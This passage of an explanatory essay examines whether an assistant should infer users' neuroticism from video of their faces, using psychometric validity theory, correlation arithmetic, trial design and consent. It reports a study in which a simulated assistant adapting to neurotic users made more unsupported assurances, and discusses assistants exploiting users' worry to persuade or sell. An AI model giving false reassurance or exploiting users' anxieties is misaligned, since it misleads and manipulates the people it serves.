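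Errors can enter at every step:

- *Frames*: glasses, a desk lamp or a badly placed camera can change the score when nothing about the user has changed.
- *Score*: the network may have learned to predict raters' impressions, or the user's age, instead of neuroticism.
- *Threshold*: two users on either side of the cut-off may be almost identical, but only one gets the extra reassurance. The line in the prompt also leaves out the uncertainty, so it reads the same whether it has a 30% or a 90% chance of being true.
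- *Reply*: the language model may not do what the prompt asks. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, found that assistants had trouble overriding their default habits even when they had the user's correct preference.
- *Reaction*: a frown at a patronising reply looks much like a frown of worry.

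### How often a flag is right

Applying a threshold turns a correlation into a decision about one person. If predicted and actual scores together follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the correlation alone determines how often that decision is right. Mõttus (2022) calculates this for thirds of the population in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*. At r = .25, 43.6% of people in the top third on one measure are also in the top third on the other, compared with 33.3% by chance. He concludes that statements such as "someone high in x is likely to be high in y" are usually wrong.

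The assistant flags a fifth of its users, so the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above average. For a user with a predicted score of x standard deviations, actual neuroticism follows a bell curve centred on r × x, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chance that this user is actually in the top fifth is the area under that curve above 0.84. Averaging this chance over everyone with a predicted score above 0.84 gives the third column of the table.

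| Correlation | Where a correlation of this size comes from | Flagged users in the most neurotic fifth | Flagged users calmer than average | Flagged users in the calmest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Guessing | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| .035 | People comparing pairs of neutral faces, for extraversion | 21% | 48% | 19% |
| .24 | An algorithm trained on photographs | 30% | 37% | 11% |
| .50 | A questionnaire filled in by someone who knows the user well | 44% | 22% | 4% |
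| .70 | A second neuroticism questionnaire | 56% | 10% | 1% |

Mõttus estimated the last two correlations, and the .50 is for personality traits in general. Connelly and Ones found somewhat lower figures for emotional stability, even when family members did the rating.

With 1,000 users and r = .24, the assistant flags the 200 users with the highest scores, but only 60 of them are among the 200 most neurotic. It misses the other 140. Flagging only the top twentieth of scores would raise the share of flagged users who are in the most neurotic fifth only from 30% to 36%, and the assistant would miss about 180 people in that fifth.

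The photograph also reduces the typical size of a prediction error by only about 3%, since the standard deviation of the errors falls from 1 to √(1 − .24²), or about .97.

### Why a longer call does not correct the score

A ten-minute call at 30 frames a second produces 18,000 frames. Averaging across them removes errors that differ from frame to frame, such as those caused by a blink or a half-formed word. It doesn't remove errors that all the frames share, such as those caused by the person having a bad afternoon, so more frames can't fully make up for the weakness of a single picture.

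Suppose a man of average neuroticism has a crease between his brows and a lamp directly overhead, which together add one standard deviation to his score in every frame. The score also varies at random between frames, with a standard deviation of 1. If these random errors were independent, averaging 18,000 frames would reduce the random error to 1/√18,000, or about .007. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the error would be larger than that, but with enough frames it would still be small. The average would remain one standard deviation too high.

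The extra frames can even make the system more confident in the wrong score. If it calculates its confidence from how much the frames agree, that confidence will be close to 100% by the end of the call. Calls from other rooms would remove the effect of the lamp but not the effect of the crease.

### When the reply changes the next score

Once the assistant starts to adapt, the user's expression is partly a reaction to the adaptation. Suppose the program wrongly scores a calm woman at 0.9, above the cut-off of 0.84. Like the calm user in the earlier example, she frowns at the long explanations, and the frown raises her next score to 1.4, so she stays flagged.

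The other user is a man who really does worry, and he scores 1.1. The reassurance works, his face relaxes, and his score falls by 0.5, to 0.6. That is below the cut-off, so the assistant stops reassuring him. His worry returns, his score goes back up to 1.1, and the reassurance starts again. The assistant therefore keeps interrupting reassurance that helps this man, while it continues to reassure the first user, who finds it annoying.

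These numbers are invented, but something similar can happen whenever replies affect the user's expression and the software doesn't account for this. A developer could score users only before any adaptation begins, but that leaves only a short stretch of video from a single occasion. Continuing the reassurance once it has started would protect the man in the example, but it would make the mistake about the woman permanent. The developer can't tell from the score alone which of the two users the assistant is dealing with. To find out, the developer would need to compare them with similar users who were randomly chosen not to get the reassurance.

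### Adapting to a trait that the system knows

Even if a system's estimate of a user's personality were perfect, adapting to it might not help. In August 2026, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique tested this in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, using 9,000 text dialogues about booking hotels and restaurants. Language models played both the assistant and the user. Each simulated user had instructions to show a high or low level of one Big Five trait without naming it.

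The assistant worked under one of three conditions: it had no information about personality, it was told to adapt to the user's personality as it came across in the dialogue, or it received the true label and a description of the trait. Two other language models then scored the dialogues and, for matched pairs, chose the one the user would probably have found more satisfying.

Both kinds of adaptation did better than none. The judges preferred the assistant with the true label in 57% of pairs and the one without information in 39%, and the rest were ties. For the assistant that adapted to the dialogue, the figures were 60% and 35%. In a direct comparison, the judges preferred the assistant that adapted to the dialogue over the one with the true label by 52% to 43%.

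For neurotic users, using the true label beat using no information by 64% to 35%, and adapting to the dialogue won by 68% to 31%. But the assistant also became less truthful, making more claims that neither the dialogue nor the database supported. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | No information | Adapting to the dialogue | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the user's requirements, neurotic users | 3.97 | 4.09 | 3.83 |
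| Truthfulness, neurotic users | 4.54 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Meeting the user's requirements, all users | 4.41 | 4.53 | 4.49 |
| Truthfulness, all users | 4.71 | 4.61 | 4.54 |

Truthfulness fell about twice as much, or slightly more, for neurotic users as for users in general, plausibly because the easiest way to calm someone is to give assurances one can't support. An invented detail about a restaurant may do little harm, but a worried user could be fined if a tax assistant wrongly tells them they have nothing to declare.

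The true label sometimes made the assistant's responses worse. When users were labeled disagreeable, two of the three language models copied their hostile tone, and overall the judges preferred the assistant without information by 68% to 32%. The label also did worse than no information for introverted users, whose introversion hardly showed in their short messages. Across the ten traits, the label tended to help more when users expressed the trait more visibly in their messages (a rank correlation of .69), so a camera would add least where knowing the trait helped most.

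These results are hard to apply to people because the users were simulated. The neurotic ones scored 4.94 out of 5 for how strongly they showed the trait, while real people high in neuroticism often hide it. The experiment also did not ask real people with the trait whether they were satisfied. Human annotators who judged 175 of the pairs agreed with each other only 47% of the time, and with the language models 59% of the time. Nor did the experiment test what happens when the label is wrong. If the assistant's estimates correlated with the trait at r = .24, seven in ten of its flags would be wrong.

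### Matching the assistant's personality to the user's

Experiments with real users have mostly tested whether people prefer an assistant whose personality resembles their own. Participants described their own personalities in questionnaires, so the results don't depend on judging personality from faces.

The largest of these studies, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), had 1,000 British adults discuss a controversial topic with GPT-5 for a few minutes. The model took one side and behaved like either an extravert or an introvert. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted version about equally. Introverts trusted the introverted version less than extraverts did (r = .19) and were less satisfied with it (r = .24), the opposite of what would be expected if people preferred a model with a personality like their own.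 Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. Sharing the user's opinion increased trust much more reliably than sharing the user's level of extraversion.

Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, gave 150 American adults one of three versions of a travel-planning assistant, which showed all the Big Five traits at a low, medium or high level. People whose own profile was closer to the assistant's trusted it more (.29) and liked it more (.30). But the medium version was closest to most users and also got the best ratings, so closeness would have been correlated with ratings even if matching had no effect. After controlling for version, the match explained only another 1% to 2.5% of the variation in ratings, and only the result for trust reached even borderline significance. A developer could get most of the benefit by giving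 everyone the medium version.

*Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and Fu, 2026) did find that matching helped. Participants put more trust in the extraverted assistant if they were more extraverted than conscientious, and in the conscientious assistant if they were more conscientious than extraverted. The study had only 26 participants, mostly young men who worked in or studied computing, so it is weak evidence against the larger British experiment. The style participants trusted most also depended on the task, with the extraverted assistant preferred for planning a holiday, the neutral one for choosing a phone and the conscientious one for checking a health claim.

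None of these experiments tested the video assistant's approach, which is to try to compensate for a user's worry rather than imitate it, since few people want a nervous assistant to help with their taxes. Whether this helps people high in neuroticism is still an open question.

### Other ways to find out what a user wants

The assistant could ask, "Shall I explain every box, or only the ones you ask about?" It could then decide how much to explain without estimating the user's neuroticism. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used eight sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality while discussing stress, a nightmare or a problem with a team. They wanted different personalities for different conversations and valued having the control. The study was exploratory, so it is better evidence that people will use such controls than that the controls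 improve the help they get.

A stable trait can't account for preferences that change with the situation. Li and colleagues built a benchmark with four simulated users based on television characters. Each had 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how much it should explain and when it should act without asking. In 18 of the 56 cases, the same character wanted different things at work and in private life. A language model that read an anonymised profile of each character predicted the preferences barely better than chance (46.4% against 45.2%). Four fictional people are a small sample, and the researchers wanted the profiles to reveal little. Still, the benchmark illustrates that an assistant could know a lot about a person without knowing how that person wants it to behave.

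If developers want a trait score, a short questionnaire gives a much better one than a face. Rahman and Desai used a 20-item version with four statements per trait, and its scores correlate at .85 to .93 with those of the 50-item version. Mõttus gives a correlation of .70 between two different neuroticism questionnaires. At that correlation, 56% of the users flagged by a questionnaire would be in the most neurotic fifth, compared with 30% of those flagged by the photo algorithm. This comparison favors the questionnaire, because the criterion is also a questionnaire and both record the same person's view of themselves. Users could also fake their answers, but they have little reason to when the only result is a change of tone.

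The user's own words also appear to be a poor basis for a trait score. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which the kinds of words they used explained about 5% of the variation in self-reported traits. This is a correlation of about .22, close to the photo algorithm's. In *PersonaTAB*, Inoue, Wang and Li (2025) gave GPT-4o the words, laughter and interruptions from telephone conversations. Its scores correlated with listeners' impressions of the speakers at .18 on average and .12 for neuroticism.

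Words are more useful for what they say directly. If a user writes "I'm scared I'll get fined", the assistant can explain how fines work without knowing whether the user is anxious in general. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues tested a similar condition, in which the assistant adapted to the dialogue, and it did better overall than the condition that used the true label. Mistakes also tend to be brief, because a user who doesn't want reassurance can reply "just tell me what goes in box 12", and the assistant can stop reassuring them. The user's reaction distorts an estimate of a trait, but the assistant needs it to learn how the user wants to be helped.

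### What a wrong score costs

There is a reasonable case for adapting to the estimate when the stakes are low. Asking users what they want interrupts them, and some of those who most want reassurance may not like to say so. Participants in Abukar and colleagues' study welcomed automatic adaptation almost as much as choosing a style themselves. A slightly patronising sentence does little damage, and the user can object to it. Small correlations can also matter across large numbers of people, as Mõttus points out. If a system with a million users gave extra reassurance to the 200,000 with the highest estimated neuroticism, and the estimates had a validity of r = .24, it would reach about 60,000 of the 200,000 most neurotic users, compared with 40,000 if it picked users at random.

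Whether the score is worth using depends on how much reassurance harms people who aren't in the most neurotic fifth. Suppose reassurance raises the well-being of each person in that fifth by 10 points and lowers everyone else's by c points. At r = .24, 30% of flagged users are in that fifth, so reassuring flagged users is worthwhile if c is below about 4.3 (.30 × 10 = .70 × 4.3). Among unflagged users, 17.4% are in that fifth, so reassuring them is also worthwhile if c is below about 2.1. The score therefore changes whom the system should reassure only if c is between about 2.1 and 4.3.

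If the harm is below 2.1 points, the assistant should reassure everybody, and if it is above 4.3, it should reassure nobody. The score improves the decision only between those values. The range narrows to 2.4–2.7 at r = .035 and widens to 1.2–13 at r = .70. So if an adaptation is nearly harmless, that is a reason to offer it to everyone, which doesn't require a camera.

Persuasion is different because a correct score can do more harm than a wrong one. A company that knows a customer is prone to worry could explain a product's risks more clearly, or use the worry to sell insurance. A wrong score costs the seller almost nothing, so even a weak one may be profitable across millions of customers. Evidence that such tailoring works is mixed. MoveTheNeedle.news reports a study in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in about 64% of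 the debates where one side did better. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, though, matching extraversion did not change how far people's opinions moved. Some users may be easier to exploit. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that lonely consumers may be willing to pay higher prices when dealing with a humanlike chatbot.

In mental-health support, the worst mistake is to miss someone who needs help. At r = .24, the flag misses 70% of the most neurotic fifth. Neuroticism is also a lasting trait, and a person who is usually calm can still have a crisis. A system that answered unflagged users more briskly could do so during a crisis. False reassurance is also more dangerous here than in a restaurant booking, so the loss of truthfulness that Shoaeinaeini and colleagues found would matter more. Whatever a person's face looks like, the system can ask how they are feeling and respond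 to the answer.

Refusing someone a service is the hardest use of these estimates to defend. Suppose an insurer's video assistant turned away the fifth of applicants whose faces it scored highest for neuroticism. If those scores correlated with actual neuroticism at r = .24, then of every 200 people refused, about 73 would be calmer than average, and 23 would be among the calmest fifth of all applicants. These people would have no chance to correct the mistake in conversation, and if it came from the shape of their brows, they would probably be refused again the next time they applied.

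## The evidence to require before such a system is used

Psychologists have spent decades working out when a score is good enough to act on. They developed their methods for exams, aptitude tests and questionnaires. But Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) applies the same principles to "any means of observing or documenting consistent behaviors or attributes", which includes software that scores a face.

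### Validity as an argument for a use

In Messick's account, validity is a property of how someone interprets a test score and acts on it, not of the test itself. So nobody can say whether a neuroticism score inferred from a face is valid until the developer says what the score is for.

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this idea into a method. The developer writes out every inference between the score and the decision, then looks for evidence for each one. Messick describes Kane's example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane listed seven assumptions to check for this test, and strong evidence for one does not support the others.

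*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the main professional guide in the United States, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends this definition because it treats interpretation and use as a single idea. Some theorists object that they are separate questions, since a score can measure exactly what it should and still be used badly. The dispute matters little for the tax assistant, because its developer has to show both that the score reflects neuroticism and that acting on it helps.

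The 2014 edition of the Standards is still current. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people revising it, and at a 2026 conference session AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on the proposed changes. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, respondents asked for coverage of AI and machine learning.

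The 2014 edition describes five sources of evidence:

- *Content*: does the test sample enough of the trait? An anxiety test that measures only bodily reactions misses anxious thoughts, and a camera has much the same problem.
- *Response processes*: what produces the score? Someone marking an essay shouldn't be swayed by the handwriting, and a program scoring neuroticism shouldn't be swayed by a desk lamp.
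- *Internal structure*: do the parts fit together as the theory predicts? Scores for the five traits should correlate with one another roughly as questionnaire scores do.
- *Relations to other variables*: does the score agree with other measures of the trait, and not with measures of something else?
- *Consequences*: what happens to people when someone uses the score?

### Eight tests for the tax assistant

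The table lists tests based on these sources, roughly from least to most expensive, so that a weak project fails before much money is spent on it. The Standards leave cut-offs to professional judgment, so those in the table are proposals, meant for an assistant that changes only its tone and the length of its explanations. If a result falls between the values in the last two columns, the system needs more development and another test on a new sample of users.

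| Test | People needed | Passes | Stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the action | None | An outsider can say what result would refute each part | No action depends on the score |
| Repeat the scores | 200 | Scores from different days correlate at .80 or more, and glasses or lighting shift them by less than 0.1 standard deviations | Scores from different days correlate below .50 |
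| Compare with self-report, friends and behaviour | 1,540 new users | The whole 95% interval for the correlation with self-report is above .20, and the other measures point the same way | The whole interval is below .20 |
| Allow for age, sex, ethnicity, attractiveness and expression | The same users | A correlation of at least .10 remains | What remains can't be told from zero |
| Compare with the transcript and with asking | The same users | Adding the face improves predictions enough to change decisions | It adds nothing useful |
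| Compare errors across groups | About 1,570 per large group | Equally neurotic people get scores within 0.1 standard deviations of each other | A larger gap remains after attempts to fix it |
| Check confidence and abstention | The same users | Stated chances match questionnaires, and withheld scores are less accurate than released ones | Confidence is unrelated to accuracy |
| Run a randomised trial | At least 1,570 per arm | Users do better with real scores than with shuffled scores or no adaptation | The trial rules out a worthwhile gain over shuffled scores, or finds harm |

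### Writing down the claim

For the tax assistant, the claim might be: "Users whose score on their first call is in the top fifth worry more in daily life than other users. Longer explanations and reassurance make them less worried without increasing their mistakes on the form."

Separating a trait from a mood requires recordings from several days, but most people fill in a tax form about once a year. The developer must either claim that one call is enough or find a service that people use more often.

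The developer must also state in the claim what the assistant will do differently because of the personality score. *An alternative method to analyse the biomarker‐strategy design* gives the equivalent rule in medicine, where a test that guides treatment must sort patients into groups that need different care. A developer who wants neuroticism scores for "personalisation" in general has not yet made a claim that can be tested.

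An accurate prediction is not enough to justify acting on it. The Standards describe a school district that keeps children with low readiness scores out of kindergarten. The scores may correctly predict which children will struggle there, but those children might also gain the most from going.

### Scores from other days and other rooms

The developer records 200 volunteers on two days at least a week apart, at home and on their own devices, with all adaptation switched off. Each volunteer also repeats a short passage with and without glasses, under different lights, and on a phone and a laptop, in random order. Volunteers report their mood at every recording. If scores rise on days when they feel tense, the program is partly measuring tension.

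If scores from two days correlate at .80, about 64% of the users flagged on one day would also be flagged on the other. At a correlation of .50, the figure would be 44%. With 200 people, an observed correlation of .80 has a margin of error of about .05.

Small shifts matter because the assistant uses a cut-off. If glasses raised scores by half a standard deviation, the share of glasses-wearers flagged would rise from 20% to 37%. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would raise it to 23%. The developer should also edit recordings digitally, as Bayerischer Rundfunk did with the bookshelf.

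### Checking against the person

Next, the developer freezes the software and tests it on people whose data was not used to develop it. Someone other than the developer should hold the correct answers. Liao and colleagues suspect that some reported progress on public datasets came from researchers tuning their programs to the test data after its release.

The participants should resemble the assistant's real users, including older people and people with poor cameras. Each should fill in a full neuroticism questionnaire and, for a week, report how worried they are when their phone prompts them at random moments. Two friends should also rate each participant, because someone who likes to seem calm may compose their face for the camera and also give calm answers on the questionnaire. The score would then match the questionnaire because both reflect the same effort to seem calm. A friend who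 has seen the person panic is less likely to be misled by that effort.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the developer's study needs about (2.8/r)² people. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false-positive rate, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. For r = .10, that is about 780 people.

But detecting a correlation only shows that it isn't zero. Estimating a small correlation to within .05 takes about 1,540 people, or (1.96/.05)². With that many, an observed correlation of .25 would mean a true value between about .20 and .30. The photo algorithm's average of .24 would narrowly miss the proposed pass mark, and its average of under .20 among MBA students would miss by more.

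The same data can also show whether the predicted traits correlate too strongly with one another, as the photo algorithm's did.

### What is left after age, sex and looks

A program could pass the comparison with questionnaires by detecting age or grooming. To check, the developer predicts neuroticism from age, sex, ethnicity, rated attractiveness, expression and picture quality, then calculates how far the face score is still related to neuroticism among people for whom that prediction is the same. This is a partial correlation:

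(r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the face score and neuroticism, a is the correlation between the face score and the simple prediction, and b is the correlation between the simple prediction and neuroticism. Suppose r is .24 and a is .80. If b is .20, a correlation of .14 remains. If b is .30, none remains, because .80 × .30 is .24.

Whether such a feature spoils the score depends on what the developer claims the score shows. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that also demands good reading. The reading demand distorts the score as a measure of knowledge, but not as a predictor of performance in a job that needs both. The assistant's developer could similarly give up the claim about neuroticism and say only that the score predicts who wants longer explanations. Facial expression would then be a legitimate clue. But the assistant would have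 no grounds for calling anyone neurotic, and its developer would still have to defend giving people longer explanations because they look old.

### What the face adds to asking

Messick recommends comparing a proposed test with other ways of achieving the same aim. For the assistant, the obvious alternatives are using the transcript and asking the user.

The combined accuracy of two predictors follows from three correlations:

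R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

R is the correlation between the best combination of the two predictors and the trait, r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each predictor with the trait, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If a face score correlates .24 with the trait and is related to the other predictor only through the trait, adding it raises R from .22 to .32 when the other predictor is a transcript, but only from .70 to .71 when it is a questionnaire.

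A developer can report accurately that the face score improves on the transcript by almost half and still have no reason to use a camera. The comparison has to include the best simple alternative. It should also cover the actual decision, by testing whether the face score predicts which explanations people want once they have answered a direct question about their preference.

In recordings made for a camera, it can be hard to tell how much the words contribute to a personality judgment. Kang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving their benchmark questions to two language models that couldn't see the video and dropping any question that both answered correctly. A developer can do something equivalent by first scoring every call from its transcript alone.

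### Errors in different groups

A program can have a good average correlation and still fail badly for some people. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial expression, facial palsy can make one side of the face droop, and many blind users don't look at the camera. Any of these might raise or lower a neuroticism score for reasons unrelated to how much the person worries.

If a group's scores ran 0.3 standard deviations too high, about 29% of its members would be flagged instead of 20%. Detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups takes about 1,570 people in each. Few developers could recruit that many people with facial palsy, but comparing about 225 of them with the main sample of 1,540 would be enough to detect a gap of 0.2. For conditions too rare even for that, the safest course is to let people switch the scoring off without having to give a reason.

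The developer should also compare correlations within each group, since scores can have the right average for a group without tracking the differences between its members. People in different countries may use the questionnaire's scale differently, so a gap between face score and self-report can come from the questionnaire. Friends' ratings and the worry reports would help to show which measure is inaccurate.

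In the 1970s, statisticians proposed several definitions of fair selection and found that they conflicted. Women, for example, report somewhat more neuroticism than men on average, so a program that matched questionnaire scores would also flag more women. Because there is no single definition of fairness to apply, the developer has to choose which errors matter most before seeing the results.

### When the software should give no score

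If the program gives each user in a group a 30% chance of being in the most neurotic fifth, about 30% of the group should score in that fifth on their questionnaires. A program that meets this standard using weak evidence will rarely give a high probability. At r = .24, the chance reaches 50% only for users whose predicted score is at least 3.5 standard deviations above average, which is about one user in 4,400.

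Buyers can use this as a quick check. If a vendor's face-based system often reports 80% or 90% confidence about someone's neuroticism, either it is based on far better evidence than anything published or the percentage measures something else, such as agreement among raters.

The program should also withhold a score when the picture is dark, the face is partly covered or the camera is unlike any in its training data. To test this rule, the developer has the program score those cases in the background and checks that the scores are less accurate than the ones it releases. Users without a score get the ordinary version of the assistant. If most of them belong to one group, withholding scores has only hidden the program's lower accuracy for that group.

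### Why the trial needs shuffled scores

The trial assigns users at random to one of three versions of the assistant. One ignores the face scores, one adapts to the user's own score, and one adapts to another user's score. The camera runs in all three, so being filmed can't explain any difference between them.

If users of the adapting assistant finish less worried than users of the ordinary one, matching reassurance to their scores may have helped, or reassurance may be good for people whoever gets it. The borrowed scores separate these explanations because they produce the same amount of reassurance but give it to the wrong people. If users do equally well with borrowed scores, the developer should consider offering the reassurance to everyone and can remove the camera.

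In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that GPT-4's tailored political messages persuaded people, but its untailored messages did so just as well. Without the untailored messages for comparison, the experiment would have made tailoring look effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) add in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their result doesn't show that personalisation can never work.

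Medical researchers use a similar design for tests that guide treatment. Gosho, Nagashima and Sato (2012), in *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*, describe trials in which one arm gets treatment chosen according to a biological marker, and the other gets either the standard treatment or one chosen at random. They distinguish *prognostic* markers, which show who will do badly whatever the treatment, from *predictive* markers, which show who will benefit from a particular treatment. A neuroticism score could easily be only prognostic. People with high scores may dislike tax forms more than other people do without benefiting more from reassurance.

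To test whether a personalised model uses someone's history, AI researchers replace it with a random other user's and see whether the answers get worse. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that the other user's history also covers different subjects, so worse answers don't prove that the model had learned anything about the person. *Less Is Personal* (2026) includes a fairer comparison, which replaces a record with one of similar content from someone else.

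If face scores partly track age, and older users prefer longer explanations, the system will do better with users' real scores than with scores borrowed from users of all ages, even if the scores contain no information about personality. The developer should therefore swap scores between users of similar age, sex and language who are filling in the same form. If the real scores still work better, the advantage is more likely to come from personality.

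The trial should separately measure how worried users feel, whether they complete the form correctly, and how often the assistant tells them something untrue. A combined "satisfaction" score could rise even if the assistant gave more false reassurance.

### How large the trial has to be

Detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two arms takes about 2 × (2.8/d)² people in each. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, that is about 1,570 people per arm, or 4,700 across all three arms. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) describes an experiment with 162 people in which a chatbot either kept a fixed style or adapted it turn by turn. With about 81 people per style, such an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more.

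Even 1,570 people per arm may be far too few for the comparison with shuffled scores. Suppose reassurance improves the outcome by 0.5 standard deviations for the most neurotic fifth of users and worsens it by 0.1 for everyone else. Both versions reassure 20 users in every 100. At r = .24, those 20 include six of the most neurotic users with real scores and four with shuffled scores. Using real scores therefore means that only two more users in every 100 get reassurance that helps them, in place of two it would harm. The average gain is 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.012 standard deviations, and detecting it would take more than 100,000 people per arm.

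The main reason is that most users get the same treatment either way. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* lists a similar criticism of medical trials in which patients without the marker receive the control treatment in both arms. The developer can avoid much of this waste by drawing the borrowed scores in advance and enrolling only users for whom the two scores would lead to different replies. About 32% of users qualify. Among them, the expected gain is about 0.04, and 11,000 people per arm would be enough.

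A large online service could run that trial, though a small company probably couldn't. A trial with 1,570 people per arm that found no difference would still rule out an average benefit much above 0.07 standard deviations. A benefit so small that it takes 100,000 people to detect would help each user very little, and users would have to be filmed to get it.

### Thresholds that rise with the stakes

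The Standards allow for stricter evidence when more depends on a score. For decisions about individuals, a simple calculation shows how much stricter it should be. If acting on a correct flag brings benefit b and acting on a wrong one does harm c, acting is worthwhile only when the chance that the flag is right exceeds c / (b + c).

The table shows how many users a well-calibrated system could act on under this rule. A flag is correct if the user is in the most neurotic fifth.

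| Cost of a wrong action | Chance needed | Users who reach it at r = .24 | Users who reach it at r = .70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain from a right one | 20% | 46% | 37% |
| Half the gain | 33% | 4% | 22% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 1 in 4,400 | 11% |
| Nine times the gain | 90% | Practically none | 0.6% |

Saying something slightly patronising might belong in the first or second row. Refusing someone insurance belongs in the last row. There, even a second neuroticism questionnaire, at about .70, would justify acting on only six people in a thousand. No plausible improvement in reading faces would be enough for such decisions, so the developer need not go beyond the written claim.

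Two uses don't fit the table. The developer of a mental-health assistant also has to show that users it doesn't flag get no less attention than before. A trial of a sales assistant should measure whether customers end up with products that suit them, not how much they buy.

### The case for asking less

Eight tests and thousands of volunteers may seem absurd for an assistant that is only meant to be a little kinder. Designers often change the tone of software without consulting the Standards, and if every such change needed a trial of 11,000 people per arm, only the largest companies could make any. Real benefits can also be small. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies in which people consistently found political advertisements slightly more persuasive when they matched their personalities, and estimates that typical matching would persuade another 2,490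 people in every 100,000.

The Standards don't require every kind of evidence in every setting, and Messick accepts gaps when the rest of the argument is strong enough. For a change of tone that users can see and reverse, a developer might reasonably release the system to volunteers after the tests that are easier to run, and use that release as the trial.

But the tests would not apply to most of the features that this objection is meant to protect. An assistant can remember that a user likes short answers, or ask whether to explain every box, without judging personality or using a camera. The tests are for systems that film people and infer lasting traits from their faces. They are also needed to check whether adapting to those traits is harmless, since Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' simulated assistant became less truthful when it adapted to neurotic users. The first two tests require only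 a written page and 200 people.

### Consent, disclosure and monitoring

How people respond to notices and consent forms is also evidence about a system's consequences, even though lawyers usually handle these documents. The Standards give the example of a personality test that predicts job performance but strikes some applicants as an invasion of privacy. Their objection doesn't make the scores less accurate, but an employer may still decide that the test isn't worth using.

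A developer can test whether consent is informed by asking users, after they read the notice, what the assistant will infer and from what. If many don't mention both personality and their face, their consent isn't informed. People who decline should get help that is just as good. The developer should also record how many decline and, as far as possible, who they are, because the accuracy results apply only to people like those who agreed.

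Telling people about the scoring may change the scores. Someone who knows that a program is scoring them for neuroticism may smile more or become tense. All the tests should therefore give participants the same notice that users of the finished product will see.

Disclosure is also a weak defence against manipulation. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people pop-up warnings about political advertisements tailored to their personality. Over three studies, the warnings did not remove the tailored advertisements' persuasive advantage. A sales assistant that exploits a customer's worry therefore can't make up for it by disclosing that it measured the worry.

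After release, new phones, software updates and different users can make earlier results invalid. Messick calls validation "a continuing process" for this reason. The developer should repeat the reliability and accuracy checks after each major change to the model. It should also keep two small, randomly chosen groups of consenting users for comparison, one with shuffled scores and one with no adaptation. Without those groups, the developer could not tell whether a fall in satisfaction came from the scoring or from a harder tax form.

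Companies that buy the software need enough access to repeat these checks on their own users. NCME's *Testing Standards* notes the tension between keeping algorithms proprietary and letting the people who use a test evaluate it. A buyer without that access can't confirm any of the results in the first table and should treat the vendor's figures as untested.

When monitoring finds harm, the remedy depends on its cause. If people with facial palsy keep getting unwanted reassurance, the score is measuring the wrong thing, and the developer should switch it off for them until that is fixed. If the program correctly identifies worriers but they hate being treated as worriers, better measurement won't help. The developer should set limits for both kinds of harm before launch, and give someone outside the product team the authority to switch the scoring off.
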